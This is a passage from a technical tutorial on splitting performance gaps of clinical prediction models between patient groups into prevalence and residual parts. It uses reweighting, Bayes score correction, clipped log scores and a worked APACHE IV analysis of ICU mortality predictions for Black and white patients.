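| Metric (group B minus group A) | Raw gap | Prevalence part at 20% | Residual gap at 20% | Prevalence part at 5% | Residual gap at 5% |
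|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +2.5 | +4.5 | −2.0 | +3.0 | −0.5 |
| PPV | −39.6 | −36.0 | −3.6 | −36.7 | −2.9 |
| Sensitivity | −10.0 | 0 | −10.0 | 0 | −10.0 |

The residual gap in accuracy depends on the reference prevalence π′ because it is itself a weighted average:

residual gap = π′ × (sensitivity gap) + (1 − π′) × (specificity gap)

Specificity is equal in the two groups, so the residual is the 10-point sensitivity gap multiplied by the reference prevalence. At a prevalence of 50%, it would be −5 points. None of these figures is more correct than the others, because each is the residual for a different hypothetical population.

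If one group has higher sensitivity and the other has higher specificity, the residual can change sign depending on the reference prevalence. The emergency admission model described earlier is more accurate for Black patients than for white patients if both groups have the Black patients' admission rate, and less accurate if both have the white patients' rate. At a prevalence of about 34%, accuracy would be equal in the two groups, but the gap in sensitivity would remain. An analyst who used that prevalence as the reference would report that prevalence explained the whole gap. The sensitivity and specificity gaps are therefore worth checking separately before interpreting a small residual.

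Under label shift, any group-blind model satisfies separation, so its residual gap is zero at every reference prevalence, apart from chance. Even a model that flagged patients at random would have no residual gap, so a zero residual gap doesn't mean that the model is good.

*The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* advises authors to report the raw and adjusted metrics together, with the assumptions behind the adjustment. For a performance gap, authors should also report the reference prevalence.

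### Correcting the scores as well

So far the reweighting has left the model's scores and decision threshold unchanged. This fixed-score version shows what would happen if the outcome became more or less common and the hospital kept using the model as before. *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* recalculates PPV and other metrics in this way for blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood. It covers prevalences from 5% to 15% and keeps sensitivity and specificity at each threshold as observed. The pipeline's developers say the analysis does not replace validation in hospitals with other rates of positive cultures.

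A hospital that knew the prevalence had changed might not go on as before, because the old scores would no longer match the patients' risks. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, correct the scores with Bayes' rule. If r is a score that is right at prevalence π, the corrected score at prevalence π′ is

r′ = (π′/π) × r / [(π′/π) × r + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π)) × (1 − r)]

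The formula applies the same two weights as before to the patient's probabilities of having and not having the outcome. It is another form of the odds rule for label shift from the previous section, so the correction is valid only under label shift.

Saerens and colleagues had case-control studies in mind, where researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease. A model trained on such data produces scores suited to a 50% prevalence. If the disease affects 5% of the patients a hospital sees, a score of 90% should become 32%.

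One test of the correction used artificial data. A neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes was applied to test sets in which one class made up between 10% and 90% of the cases. When that class made up 10%, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%, but at 40% the increase was only from 90.4% to 90.6%. The size of the benefit also depends on the model. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that the correction may make little difference when the two classes are well separated.

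On MIMIC-IV, the electrocardiogram model described earlier predicted an average risk of 40% for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, but only 5.1% of patients had it. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* corrected the scores for this and ten other conditions by adding the log odds of each condition's prevalence in the training data to the log odds of the score. This correction follows from Bayes' rule if the original scores assume a prevalence of 50%. The correction largely removed the overestimates without using any outcomes from the new hospital.

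### Prior-adjusted accuracy

Flores and colleagues combine the weights with the Bayes correction in a metric they call prior-adjusted maximum accuracy ("prior" here means prevalence). The analyst corrects every score to the reference prevalence, applies a 50% threshold, and calculates the weighted share of correct decisions. Correcting the scores is equivalent to moving the threshold. If a group's prevalence is 5% and the reference is 20%, a 50% threshold on the corrected scores is the same as a 17% threshold on the originals.

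The metric is called a "maximum" because no other threshold gives higher accuracy if the scores are calibrated and label shift holds. It therefore measures the accuracy a hospital could achieve at that prevalence by properly adjusting the model's scores, while the fixed-score version measures the accuracy it would get without any adjustment.

The two versions can give different results. Suppose the model in the example has one input, a finding that is either present or absent, and was built on data like group A's. It gives a score of 64% to patients with the finding and 8% to the others, and these scores are right for group A.

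| Accuracy with a 50% threshold | Scores unchanged | Scores corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Group A at 20% prevalence | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Group B at 20% prevalence | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Group A at 5% prevalence | 89.0% | 95.0% |
| Group B at 5% prevalence | 88.5% | 95.0% |

Correcting the scores for 5% prevalence lowers the score for patients with the finding from 64% to 27%. The model then flags nobody and correctly classifies the 95% of patients without the outcome. The residual gap at 5% prevalence is therefore zero with the corrected scores, compared with −0.5 points with the original ones. The model is still less sensitive to the finding in group B, but at this prevalence and threshold the finding doesn't affect any decision.

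The model misses every case because the metric treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, not because the Bayes correction is wrong. With a 10% threshold, the model would flag the patients with the finding at both prevalences, and the two versions would agree.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which reports on a competition to detect early cancer in the oesophagus, lists three stages at which prevalence matters: recalibrating the model, choosing the decision rule and assessing performance. Fixed-score reweighting changes only the assessment, while prior-adjusted accuracy changes all three stages. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), a study of 30 image classification tasks, warns that a decision rule chosen on the development data can work poorly at the new prevalence.

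### Which prevalence the scores start from

The Bayes correction needs the prevalence at which the original scores are calibrated. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) says that for a trained classifier this is the prevalence in the training data. Flores and colleagues' formula instead uses the prevalence in the evaluation data. When the evaluation data come from a single patient group, these prevalences can differ greatly.

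In the example, the scores are based on a prevalence of 20% because the model was built on data like group A's. If an analyst mistakenly treated them as based on group B's prevalence of 5% and corrected them to 20%, the score for patients without the finding would rise from 8% to 28%. A hospital with a 20% threshold would then flag every patient in group B.

If the scores are calibrated for a group, as a good group-aware model's would be, the correction should start from that group's own prevalence. In the label shift example from the previous section, a group-aware model would give patients with the finding a score of 50% in the first group, where prevalence is 20%, and 31% in the second, where it is 10%. With a 40% threshold, it would catch 80% of cases in the first group and none in the second. Fixed-score reweighting would leave this gap in place, although the groups differ only in prevalence.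 If the analyst corrects the second group's scores from 10% to 20% prevalence, the 31% becomes 50%, the model flags the same kinds of patients in both groups, and the residual gap disappears.

The prevalence correction carries over any errors in the original scores. Flores and colleagues show that an error keeps the same size in log odds, though it may become larger or smaller as a probability. A model that is miscalibrated in one group can therefore have a residual gap even if it ranks that group's patients as well as it ranks the other group's.

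Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, note that modern neural networks do not generally produce calibrated probabilities. They found that calibrating the scores first made Saerens and colleagues' approach hard to beat. They studied the case where the new prevalence is unknown and must be estimated from the scores, whereas an analyst studying a performance gap can count it.

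### Averaging over a range of prevalences

An analyst who doesn't want to pick one reference prevalence can average over several. The simplest way is to average the two splits, which gives a residual gap of −1.25 points in the accuracy example. For two causes, this average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors.

Flores and colleagues use corrected scores to compare the groups at each prevalence between the two groups' prevalences. They attribute the average difference to the model working differently in the two groups, and the rest of the raw gap to label shift. They use this method to compare predicted deaths of Black and white patients in intensive care.

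The prevalences are spaced evenly in log odds because the prevalence of a condition can differ between populations by orders of magnitude. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, even spacing on the ordinary scale would put about nine-tenths of the weight above 1 in 1,000, while even spacing in log odds puts about half of it there.

When prevalences from 5% to 20% are spaced evenly in log-odds, their average is 11.0%, compared with 12.5% on the ordinary scale. If the model's decisions stay the same over this range, the residual gap in accuracy is 11.0% of the 10-point sensitivity gap, or −1.1 points, and the prevalence part is +3.6 points.

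The spacing and range of the prevalences are both conventions. Another group with a prevalence of 40% would have a different range and a different average, so residual gaps from several pairs of groups are not directly comparable. Averaging does prevent an analyst from choosing, on purpose or by accident, the single prevalence that makes the gap look largest or smallest.

### The clipped log score

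Flores and colleagues show that accuracy averaged over many prevalences can be calculated in one pass, with a formula close to log loss, even though the scores and weights change with each prevalence.

The first step is to correct every score to a prevalence of 50%, which gives a corrected score q. With a 50% threshold, the model flags a patient at prevalence π exactly when q is at least 1 − π. For example, a patient with q = 90% is flagged at every prevalence of 10% or more. Over a prevalence range of 5% to 20%, the model is therefore wrong below 10% and right from 10% up if the patient has the outcome, and the reverse if the patient does not.

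The second step adds up the prevalences at which the model is right. A patient with the outcome counts in proportion to π, and a small step in log odds has the length dπ/[π(1 − π)]. Multiplying the two leaves dπ/(1 − π), whose integral is a logarithm. For a range from a to b, the totals are

patient with the outcome: log clip(q) − log(1 − b)

patient without the outcome: log(1 − clip(q)) − log(a)

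Here clip(q) equals q if q lies between 1 − b and 1 − a, and otherwise equals the nearer end of that range. For prevalences from 5% to 20%, the range is 80% to 95%. To get the average accuracy, the analyst averages the first quantity over patients with the outcome and the second over patients without it, adds the two averages, and divides the sum by the width of the range in log odds.

The terms log clip(q) and log(1 − clip(q)) are the log loss terms with the sign reversed. Ordinary log loss averages over every possible prevalence, including ones no hospital will see, and penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. With clipping, a score of 99.9% has no larger a penalty than one of 95%, because both lead to the same decision at every prevalence from 5% to 20%.

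### Adding the cost of errors

The last input is the cost ratio c, the best threshold given the harms of a false alarm and a missed case. Flores and colleagues replace accuracy with a form of net benefit that gives one point for each case the model catches and c/(1 − c) points for each patient it correctly leaves unflagged. In their syphilis example, unnecessary treatment does perhaps a thirtieth of the harm of a missed case, so a correctly unflagged patient earns about 1/30 of a point.

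Two changes make the clipped log score account for the costs. The analyst corrects the scores to a prevalence of 1 − c instead of 50%, and multiplies the average for patients without the outcome by c/(1 − c). Flores and colleagues call the result the DCA log score, after decision curve analysis, which compares models by net benefit at different thresholds. The constant in their published theorem is twice as large as it should be, which matters when splitting a gap because the averaged part has to be in the same units as the raw gap.

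With a cost ratio of 10%, a correctly unflagged patient in the example earns 1/9 of a point. Net benefit per patient is 0.220 in group A and 0.125 in group B, so group B trails, although it led on accuracy. Corrected to a prevalence of 90%, the model's scores are 98% for patients with the finding and 75% for the others, which clip to 95% and 80%. The formula then gives an average net benefit of 0.166 in group A and 0.155 in group B. The raw gap of −0.095 therefore splits into −0.084 due to prevalence and a residual of −0.011, which is equivalent to about one fewer case caught per 100 patients.

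The large prevalence part does not mean that the model serves group B poorly, because group B has fewer cases to catch and even a perfect model would have a lower net benefit there. Flores and colleagues accept this dependence on prevalence because a caught case keeps the same value at every prevalence, which makes it meaningful to add and average the results. They also define weighted accuracy, a version of net benefit that gives a perfect model a score of 1 at any prevalence, but the value of a caught case then changes with prevalence.

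Clipping can change which model looks best. *A Consequentialist Critique* applies clipping with prevalence held fixed and the cost ratio varying. Its example is whether to give women a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer, for which experts have proposed thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models, one of which they had trained specifically for a 2% threshold. That model had the worst ordinary log loss (0.193, compared with 0.155 or 0.156 for the others) but the best log loss over the range of proposed thresholds (0.0123, compared with 0.0153). Similarly, a model might have a worse log loss in one of two patient groups only because of errors at risks that never affect a decision.

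### Why reweighting cannot remove an AUC gap

Reweighting to a different prevalence doesn't change AUC, because every pair of patients being compared gets the same weight, π′/π × (1 − π′)/(1 − π), and the weights cancel. Correcting the scores for the new prevalence doesn't change AUC either, because Bayes' rule raises or lowers all of them without changing their order. The prevalence part of an AUC gap is therefore always zero, and the whole gap is residual.

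*A mechanism-guided simulation framework for synthetic tax-risk data* shows how prevalence affects performance measures outside medicine, using simulated companies. The study resampled its test data to prevalences between 1% and 20%, which has the same effect as weighting but adds some random noise. Across this range, one model's AUC stayed near 0.971, while its area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.670 to 0.916.

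Flores and colleagues prove that the AUC of a calibrated model equals its prior-adjusted accuracy averaged over a range of prevalences (the theorem as printed has a stray factor of one half, which would give a perfect model an AUC of 0.5). The model's scores determine this range, so the AUCs of two groups with different spreads of scores average accuracy over different prevalences. An AUC gap can therefore differ in size, and even in direction, from the gap in average accuracy over a range the analyst fixes for both groups.

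An AUC gap between patient groups must come from differences in how scores are distributed among patients with the same outcome. Identifying the cause requires weights that depend on the patients' inputs.

### Few cases and large weights

The reweighted metric can be much less certain than the raw one. In group B, the sensitivity of 60% comes from only 50 patients, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points either way, compared with about 2 points for the specificity, which comes from 950 patients.

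At group B's own prevalence, sensitivity has only 5% of the weight in accuracy, so its uncertainty hardly matters, and the interval for accuracy is 1.9 points either way. Reweighting to a higher prevalence widens the interval because it gives the 50 patients with the condition more weight without adding any information about them. At 20% prevalence, each of them counts four times as much and the interval is 3.1 points either way. At 50%, each counts ten times as much and the interval grows to 6.9 points.

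The interval for the residual gap also includes the uncertainty in group A's accuracy. At 20% prevalence, the residual of −2.0 points has an interval of about −5.8 to +1.8, so these data are not enough to conclude that the model does worse in group B at equal prevalence. With 10,000 patients in each group and the same percentages, the interval would be about −3.2 to −0.8.

An error in group B's reweighted accuracy also shifts the two parts of the gap in opposite directions. If the 84.0% is two points too low, the true residual gap is zero and the true prevalence part is +2.5, but their sum does not change. A study can therefore measure the raw gap quite precisely even when the sizes of its two parts remain uncertain.

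Reweighting the group with more cases gives a narrower interval for the residual gap. Lowering group A's prevalence from 20% to 5% gives each of its 200 patients with the outcome a weight of 0.25, and the interval for its accuracy stays at about ±2 points. The interval for the residual gap is then about ±2.8 points at 5% prevalence, compared with ±3.8 at 20%. However, the gap is also smaller at 5%, so the narrower interval does not make it easier to detect.

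Pfohl and colleagues choose their weights partly to avoid the extreme values that can result from dividing by the probability of belonging to a group when that probability is small. Their weights are proportional to the probability, so they can't exceed a fixed limit. This keeps the reweighted population estimate stable, but the group's own metric is still estimated from however many cases the group has. For confidence intervals, they draw 10,000 random resamples of the test patients and recalculate the metrics each time, treating the weights as fixed.

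Fixed weights leave out the uncertainty in the prevalences. Group A's prevalence of 20% is estimated from 1,000 patients, so the true value might plausibly be 22.5%. Group B's reweighted accuracy would then be 83.3% instead of 84.0%. An analyst can account for this uncertainty by recalculating the prevalences and weights in every resample.

Unequal error costs make the problem worse. With a cost ratio of 10%, a detected case counts nine times as much as a correctly unflagged patient, so at 20% prevalence almost all the uncertainty in group B's net benefit comes from the 50 patients with the outcome. Flores and colleagues warn that the combination of label shift and asymmetric costs causes high variance and possibly bias, and leave the problem for future work.

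Some groups are too small to reweight. In a group with five deaths, like many in the intensive care study described earlier, correctly flagging one more death would raise accuracy by 4 percentage points at a reference prevalence of 20%, more than the raw gap between groups A and B.

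## A worked case: predicted deaths of Black and white patients in intensive care

Flores and colleagues applied their method of averaging over prevalences to a real performance gap. They compared how well the APACHE IV score predicted death in hospital for Black and white patients in American intensive care units. Accuracy and AUC were higher for Black patients. At equal prevalence, however, accuracy was lower for Black patients, so they attributed the whole advantage in raw accuracy to prevalence.

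### The score and the patients

APACHE stands for Acute Physiology, Age, and Chronic Health Evaluation. Hospitals use it mainly to compare intensive care units, by checking the deaths in each unit against the number the score predicts. It is a logistic regression on data from a patient's first 24 hours in the unit. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (Sarkar, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that APACHE's developers used 142 variables from 104 units in 45 US hospitals. Some of the studies below use APACHE IVa, a minor update.

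The APACHE IVa score is group-blind because race is not among its inputs. *The Case for Telemedicine-Enhanced Nighttime Staffing in a Neuro-ICU* lists the inputs as age, acute physiology, emergency surgery, readmission to intensive care, mechanical ventilation, coma scale, seven chronic conditions, where the patient came from and admission diagnosis. The score's exact weights are harder to check because the model is proprietary, as Feng and Dubin (2021) point out in *Identifying early-measured variables associated with APACHE IVa providing incorrect in-hospital mortality predictions*.

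The patients come from eICU, a database that grew out of a Philips Healthcare service in which remote staff help monitor intensive care patients. It holds 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015 (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*). Nearly a third of the stays have no APACHE IV prediction, for example because the patient had burns or had already been in intensive care during the same hospital visit. Researchers must complete training and sign an agreement to use the full database, but anyone can use a subset of it. Flores and colleagues use the subset for their main charts and repeat the analysis on the full data in their appendix.

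### Prevalence against mechanism

The first decomposition uses the prevalence split from the previous section with a 50% threshold. Flores and colleagues call the average gap at equal prevalence the effect of "mechanism". Accuracy was lower for Black patients at every prevalence in the range, so the mechanism part was negative and the prevalence part was larger than the raw gap.

Prevalence has this effect because APACHE rarely predicts death at a 50% threshold. In Feng and Dubin's eICU cohort, about 5% of patients had a predicted risk above 50%, while 9.9% died. The score could identify at most about half of the deaths but classified nearly all the survivors correctly, so accuracy is almost automatically higher in a group with a lower death rate.

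On the full data, the difference in prevalence can have only a small effect. Sarkar and colleagues counted deaths in 8.0% of 15,299 stays by Black patients and 8.7% of 100,694 stays by white patients. With fixed scores, the part of the gap due to prevalence equals the difference in prevalence multiplied by the difference between specificity and sensitivity, so it cannot exceed 0.7 percentage points. Correcting the scores hardly changes this, because the two prevalences are close. Flores and colleagues report the same pattern on the full data, but "at a much finer scale".

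### Calibration against sharpness

Prevalence cannot change AUC, so the higher AUC for Black patients needs a different explanation. Flores and colleagues' second decomposition provides one by splitting the gap at equal prevalence, which is the mechanism part of the first decomposition, into calibration and sharpness. Sharpness is how well the scores would separate deaths from survivors if each score were replaced by the actual death rate among patients with that score.

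Write M(π; s) for a group's accuracy at prevalence π with the original scores s, and M(π; s*) for its accuracy with scores recalibrated separately for that group. Averaging over the range of prevalences,

sharpness part = average of [M_Black(π; s*) − M_white(π; s*)]

calibration part = average of [M_Black(π; s) − M_white(π; s)] − sharpness part

A model can have a higher AUC in one group and a higher accuracy in another. In a made-up example, groups C and D each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 die, and the model gives each patient one of three scores.

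| Score | Group C: patients | Group C: deaths | Group D: patients | Group D: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 70 | 52 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 18 |
| 5% | 920 | 46 | 870 | 30 |

The scores are exactly right for group C. In group D the model ranks patients better, with an AUC of 0.83 compared with 0.76, because more of the deaths have high scores. But it overestimates the risk of patients who score 60%, since only 30% of them die. With a 50% threshold, it wrongly predicts death for 42 of these patients, and its accuracy is 91.0% in group D compared with 92.8% in group C.

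Recalibration lowers the 60% score in group D to 30%, so the model now predicts that those 60 patients will survive. Accuracy rises to 93.4% in group D and doesn't change in group C. The sharpness part is therefore +0.6 points and the calibration part is −2.4 points, which add up to the gap of −1.8 points. AUC stays at 0.83 throughout.

On the public subset, Flores and colleagues found the same pattern. The predictions were sharper for Black patients but badly miscalibrated, while miscalibration barely reduced accuracy for white patients. Because the method measures sharpness and calibration loss in units of accuracy, it shows that the calibration loss outweighs the gain in sharpness. An AUC reported next to a separate calibration statistic would not show this.

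However, they fitted the recalibrated scores to the same patients on whom they then measured accuracy. Such a fit also picks up chance patterns, which makes the recalibrated scores look better than they are, especially in smaller groups. For the smaller group, this effect exaggerates both the sharpness and the calibration loss, the two things that Flores and colleagues found for Black patients.

### What the public subset can support

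About 10% of patients in the public subset died and about 10% were Black. If death and race are roughly independent, every 1,000 patients include about ten Black patients who died. One more correct prediction among those ten would raise the group's sensitivity by ten percentage points.

When Flores and colleagues computed confidence intervals, they found that the subset allowed no conclusion about the gap, and they present the subset analysis as an illustration of the method. On the full data, the model's quality was similar for both groups, and the remaining difference in clinical utility came largely from the difference in prevalence. Predictions were still sharper and calibration still worse for Black patients, with calibration having the stronger effect, but both differences were much smaller than in the subset. The large differences in the main text's charts are therefore mostly sampling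 error, and the full-data result is more reliable.

### Other studies of APACHE's calibration

Sarkar and colleagues checked APACHE IVa on the full eICU database because some US guidelines for rationing ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic used severity scores, and nobody had examined how such scores performed across ethnic groups.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 58 | 65 |
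| Average predicted risk of death | 11.9% | 11.4% |
| Died in hospital | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Observed deaths divided by predicted deaths | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The score predicted too many deaths in both groups, and the excess was larger for Black patients. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, found the same pattern on eICU with APACHE IV, the version that Flores and colleagues used. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.66 for Black patients and 0.73 for white patients, and the AUC was 0.873 for Black patients and 0.869 for white patients. These results support the direction of both parts of the second decomposition, although the AUCs differ by only 0.004.

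Two of Zhu and colleagues' other measures are hard to compare between the groups. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, was better for Black patients (0.063 against 0.066, where lower is better), but it depends on the death rate. At the death rates in Sarkar and colleagues' data, a model that gave everyone in a group the same, correct average risk would score 0.073 for Black patients and 0.079 for white patients, a larger difference than the one observed. The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic, which adds up the squared errors in ten bands of predicted risk, was about 309 for Black patients and 1,257 for white patients, which seems to show worse calibration for white patients. But it grows with the number of patients, and there were nearly seven times as many white patients. Per patient, miscalibration was about 1.7 times as large for Black patients.

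Zhu and colleagues also built new scores from the records of one Boston hospital and tested them on eICU. Their 40-variable score had ratios of 1.02 for Black patients and 1.04 for white patients. Most of the calibration gap therefore seems to come from APACHE rather than from something that would affect any score.

Flores and colleagues call calibration on the full data "quite good" even though the score predicts many deaths that do not happen. The 50% threshold explains this, because a calibration error affects accuracy only if it puts a patient on the wrong side of the threshold, and most of the over-prediction may be far below it. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, divided intensive care patients into clusters with similar recorded data and tested APACHE IVa in each. In a low-risk cluster that held half of the stays, predicted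 mortality was 5.4% and observed mortality 2.4%. An error like this never changes a decision at 50%, but it matters a great deal when hospitals use the score to compare units. Sarkar and colleagues note that the over-prediction would make a unit with mostly Black patients appear to perform better than a unit with mostly white patients.

Modenesi and colleagues also compared calibration between Black and white patients within clusters of patients with similar data. Only two clusters had enough patients for the test, and neither showed a gap. This is weak evidence that no gap exists. In Sarkar and colleagues' data, the over-prediction is 3.9 points for Black patients and 2.7 points for white patients, a difference of 1.2. When Modenesi and colleagues tested a second model on the same group of hospitals, the interval for the overall Black–white gap extended about 2.5 points either way, so a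 gap of 1.2 could easily have gone undetected.

### What the mechanism part measures

Sarkar and colleagues' averages also show that the groups differed in more than their death rates. Patients who die have higher scores on average, so under label shift the group with the lower death rate would also have the lower average score. Black patients had a lower death rate, but their average score was 0.5 points higher. That difference is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

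Flores and colleagues assume label shift only within each group, meaning that if more Black patients died, those who died would resemble the Black patients who die now. The mechanism part measures how the records of patients with the same outcome differ between the groups, which is presentation shift. It does not measure covariate shift, and it can be large even when patients with identical records have the same risk regardless of race. Black patients in eICU were typically seven years younger than white patients. If the Black patients who died were also younger than the white patients who died, the score would predict their deaths less accurately, and this would count toward the mechanism part. The term "mechanism of prediction" therefore makes the difference sound more like a fault in the model than it may be.

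The assumption within groups is also doubtful. Flores and colleagues write that label shift suits classification but not forecasting, and APACHE IV is a forecast, since it uses the first day's data to predict a death that may come weeks later. If more Black patients died because the hospitals admitted older Black patients, for example, the reweighted accuracy would be a poor guide to the score's performance.

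The score may over-predict deaths more for Black patients because their risk really is lower than that of white patients with the same recorded data, which would be outcome shift. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that some patients have long-standing abnormal results, such as raised creatinine from chronic kidney disease, which the score may count as acute illness. Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, found a similar pattern at the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV. With age, sex, chronic illness, diagnosis and severity held equal, mortality was about one percentage point lower for Black patients than for white patients. They think that patients with poor access to primary care reach intensive care with conditions that earlier treatment would have prevented, which makes the group as a whole less sick than its records imply. Their evidence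 for this comes mainly from Australia, where Indigenous people were 2.8 times as likely as others to enter intensive care for a medical reason.

### What one overall death rate hides

Both decompositions use a single prevalence for each group, which can hide differences within the group. Xu, Maity and Dubin (2026) show this in *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance*, using Asian and white patients in eICU. Asian patients died at a slightly lower rate than white patients overall, but at a much higher rate among patients admitted with cardiac arrest. The last row is calculated by subtraction.

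| | White patients who died | Asian patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| All stays | 3,616 of 37,043 (9.8%) | 49 of 522 (9.4%) |
| Cardiac arrest | 632 of 2,968 (21.3%) | 11 of 27 (40.7%) |
| All other diagnoses | 2,984 of 34,075 (8.8%) | 38 of 495 (7.7%) |

Suppose an analyst reweighted the Asian patients to match the white patients' overall prevalence. Each death would get a weight of 1.04 and each survivor a weight just below 1, so hardly anything would change. The analyst would conclude that prevalence explains almost none of any accuracy gap and attribute the gap to mechanism. If the analyst instead matched prevalence within each diagnosis, a death after cardiac arrest would get a weight of 0.52 and any other death a weight of 1.14. Here, as described earlier, label shift may hold within strata but not overall, and the two sets of weights can give quite different answers.

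The reversal rests on 11 deaths among 27 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for that death rate runs from about 25% to 59%. Because differences in other patient data could also contribute, Xu and colleagues adjusted for 67 predictors, more than the number of Asian patients who died. Ordinary logistic regression failed, giving an estimate of −78 with a standard error of about 150,000, and a version that penalizes large coefficients shrank the difference to exactly zero. Their method, designed so that small errors in the model for white patients have little effect on the estimate, put the extra risk for Asian patients with cardiac arrest at 1.00 in log odds, with an interval of 0.05 to 1.95. That multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, with an interval of about 1.05 to 7.

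Xu and colleagues report two other such differences, in overdose among Native American patients and in diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) among Hispanic patients. With about 20 diagnoses and three ethnic groups, a few differences of this size could appear by chance. They did not analyse Black patients, so their study does not show that a similar reversal lies behind Flores and colleagues' overall prevalences. Checking would require counting deaths by diagnosis in each group, which would be possible for common diagnoses with the full eICU data but not with the public subset.

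## Reweighting patient characteristics and testing which explanation fits

The decompositions of the APACHE gap used the groups' death rates but not their ages or illnesses. To find out how much of a gap comes from differences in age and illness, an analyst has to weight patients by their inputs. Prevalence reweighting gets its weights from simple counts, but hospital records hold too many inputs for that.

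### A shared mix of patients

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get the weights from a second model. They designed their method, DISDE ("distribution shift decomposition"), to explain why a model does worse on new data than on its training data, but it works the same way for two patient groups. The analyst trains a classifier to estimate, from the inputs alone, the probability g that a patient belongs to group B. If the groups are the same size, each patient in group A gets the weight g and each patient in group B gets 1 − g. A patient in group A whose record looks typical of group B therefore gets a large weight, while a patient of a kind found only in group A gets a weight near zero.

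If the groups differ in size, the weights need a correction. With α for group B's share of all the patients, they are

group A: g / [(1 − α) × g + α × (1 − g)]

group B: (1 − g) / [(1 − α) × g + α × (1 − g)]

After weighting, both groups have the same mix of patients, which Cai and colleagues call the shared distribution. It consists mainly of the kinds of patient that are common in both groups. Write M_A and M_B for the metric in each group as it stands, and M_A(S) and M_B(S) for the metric after weighting to the shared distribution. The gap then splits into three terms:

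M_B − M_A = [M_A(S) − M_A] + [M_B(S) − M_A(S)] + [M_B − M_B(S)]

The outer brackets each compare one group under two mixes of patients, so they measure the effect of differences in P(X). The middle bracket compares the two groups under the same mix. If the model is group-blind, patients with the same inputs get the same score, so the middle bracket can only come from differences in P(Y | X), the risk given those inputs. If the model is group-aware, the middle bracket also includes the effect of any difference in the scores.

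Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew the correct answer. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Shift | First input term | P(Y given X) term | Last input term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without education as an input, moved from West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
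| Model trained only on people aged 25 or under, tested on everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Model trained on too many people aged 25 or under, tested on everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The method attributed the loss to the correct kind of shift each time. The Maryland result is the most useful for patient groups. People in Maryland tend to have more education, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. When Cai and colleagues added education to the inputs, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. A large P(Y | X) term can therefore mean that the model lacks an input, as in the earlier example of body fat and diabetes risk.

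The classifier has to capture differences in the inputs well, because any it misses stay in the weighted data and end up in the middle term. Cai and colleagues advise letting it fit the data slightly more closely than would be best for prediction. Their theory covers only metrics that average over individual patients, such as accuracy and log loss, but Pfohl and colleagues used the same weights for AUC and other metrics.

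### Two weightings of the same gap

The covariate shift version of group B, from the example with one clinical finding, shows what happens when an analyst weights on the wrong variable. In both groups, the model is right for 50% of the patients with the finding and 94% of the patients without it. The finding is more common in group A, so the model's accuracy is 80% in group A and 90% in group B.

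Each group has 1,500 patients, so the classifier's probabilities come directly from the counts. A patient with the finding belongs to group B with probability 22.6% (140 of 620), and a patient without it with probability 57.1% (1,360 of 2,380). After weighting, both groups have about 108 patients with the finding and 583 without it, and accuracy is 87.2% in both. The 10-point gap therefore splits into 7.2 points for the first input term, 0 for P(Y | X) and 2.8 for the last input term, so the difference in how common the finding is explains the whole gap.

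The split between the two input terms depends on how the shared distribution is defined. Cai and colleagues also discuss making it proportional to the smaller of the two groups' frequencies, which would change the input terms to 8.8 and 1.2 and leave the P(Y | X) term at zero.

Reweighting by prevalence gives a different answer for the same data. At group A's prevalence of 20%, group B's accuracy falls from 90% to 85.2%, so an analyst would attribute 4.8 points to prevalence and leave a residual gap of 5.2. At group B's prevalence of 10%, group A's accuracy stays at 80%, so the residual gap would be the full 10 points. Reweighting by the finding leaves no residual gap at any reference mix, because patients with the same finding have the same risk in both groups. A residual gap that changes a lot with the reference mix suggests that the chosen variable explains only part of the performance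 gap, or none of it.

The table gives both weightings for both versions of group B, in percentage points, with group B weighted to match group A.

| Version of group B | Metric | Raw gap | Explained by the finding | Residual | Explained by prevalence | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Accuracy | +10.0 | +10.0 | 0 | +4.8 | +5.2 |
| Covariate shift | PPV | 0 | 0 | 0 | −19.2 | +19.2 |
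| Label shift | Accuracy | 0 | +4.0 | −4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label shift | PPV | −19.2 | 0 | −19.2 | −19.2 | 0 |

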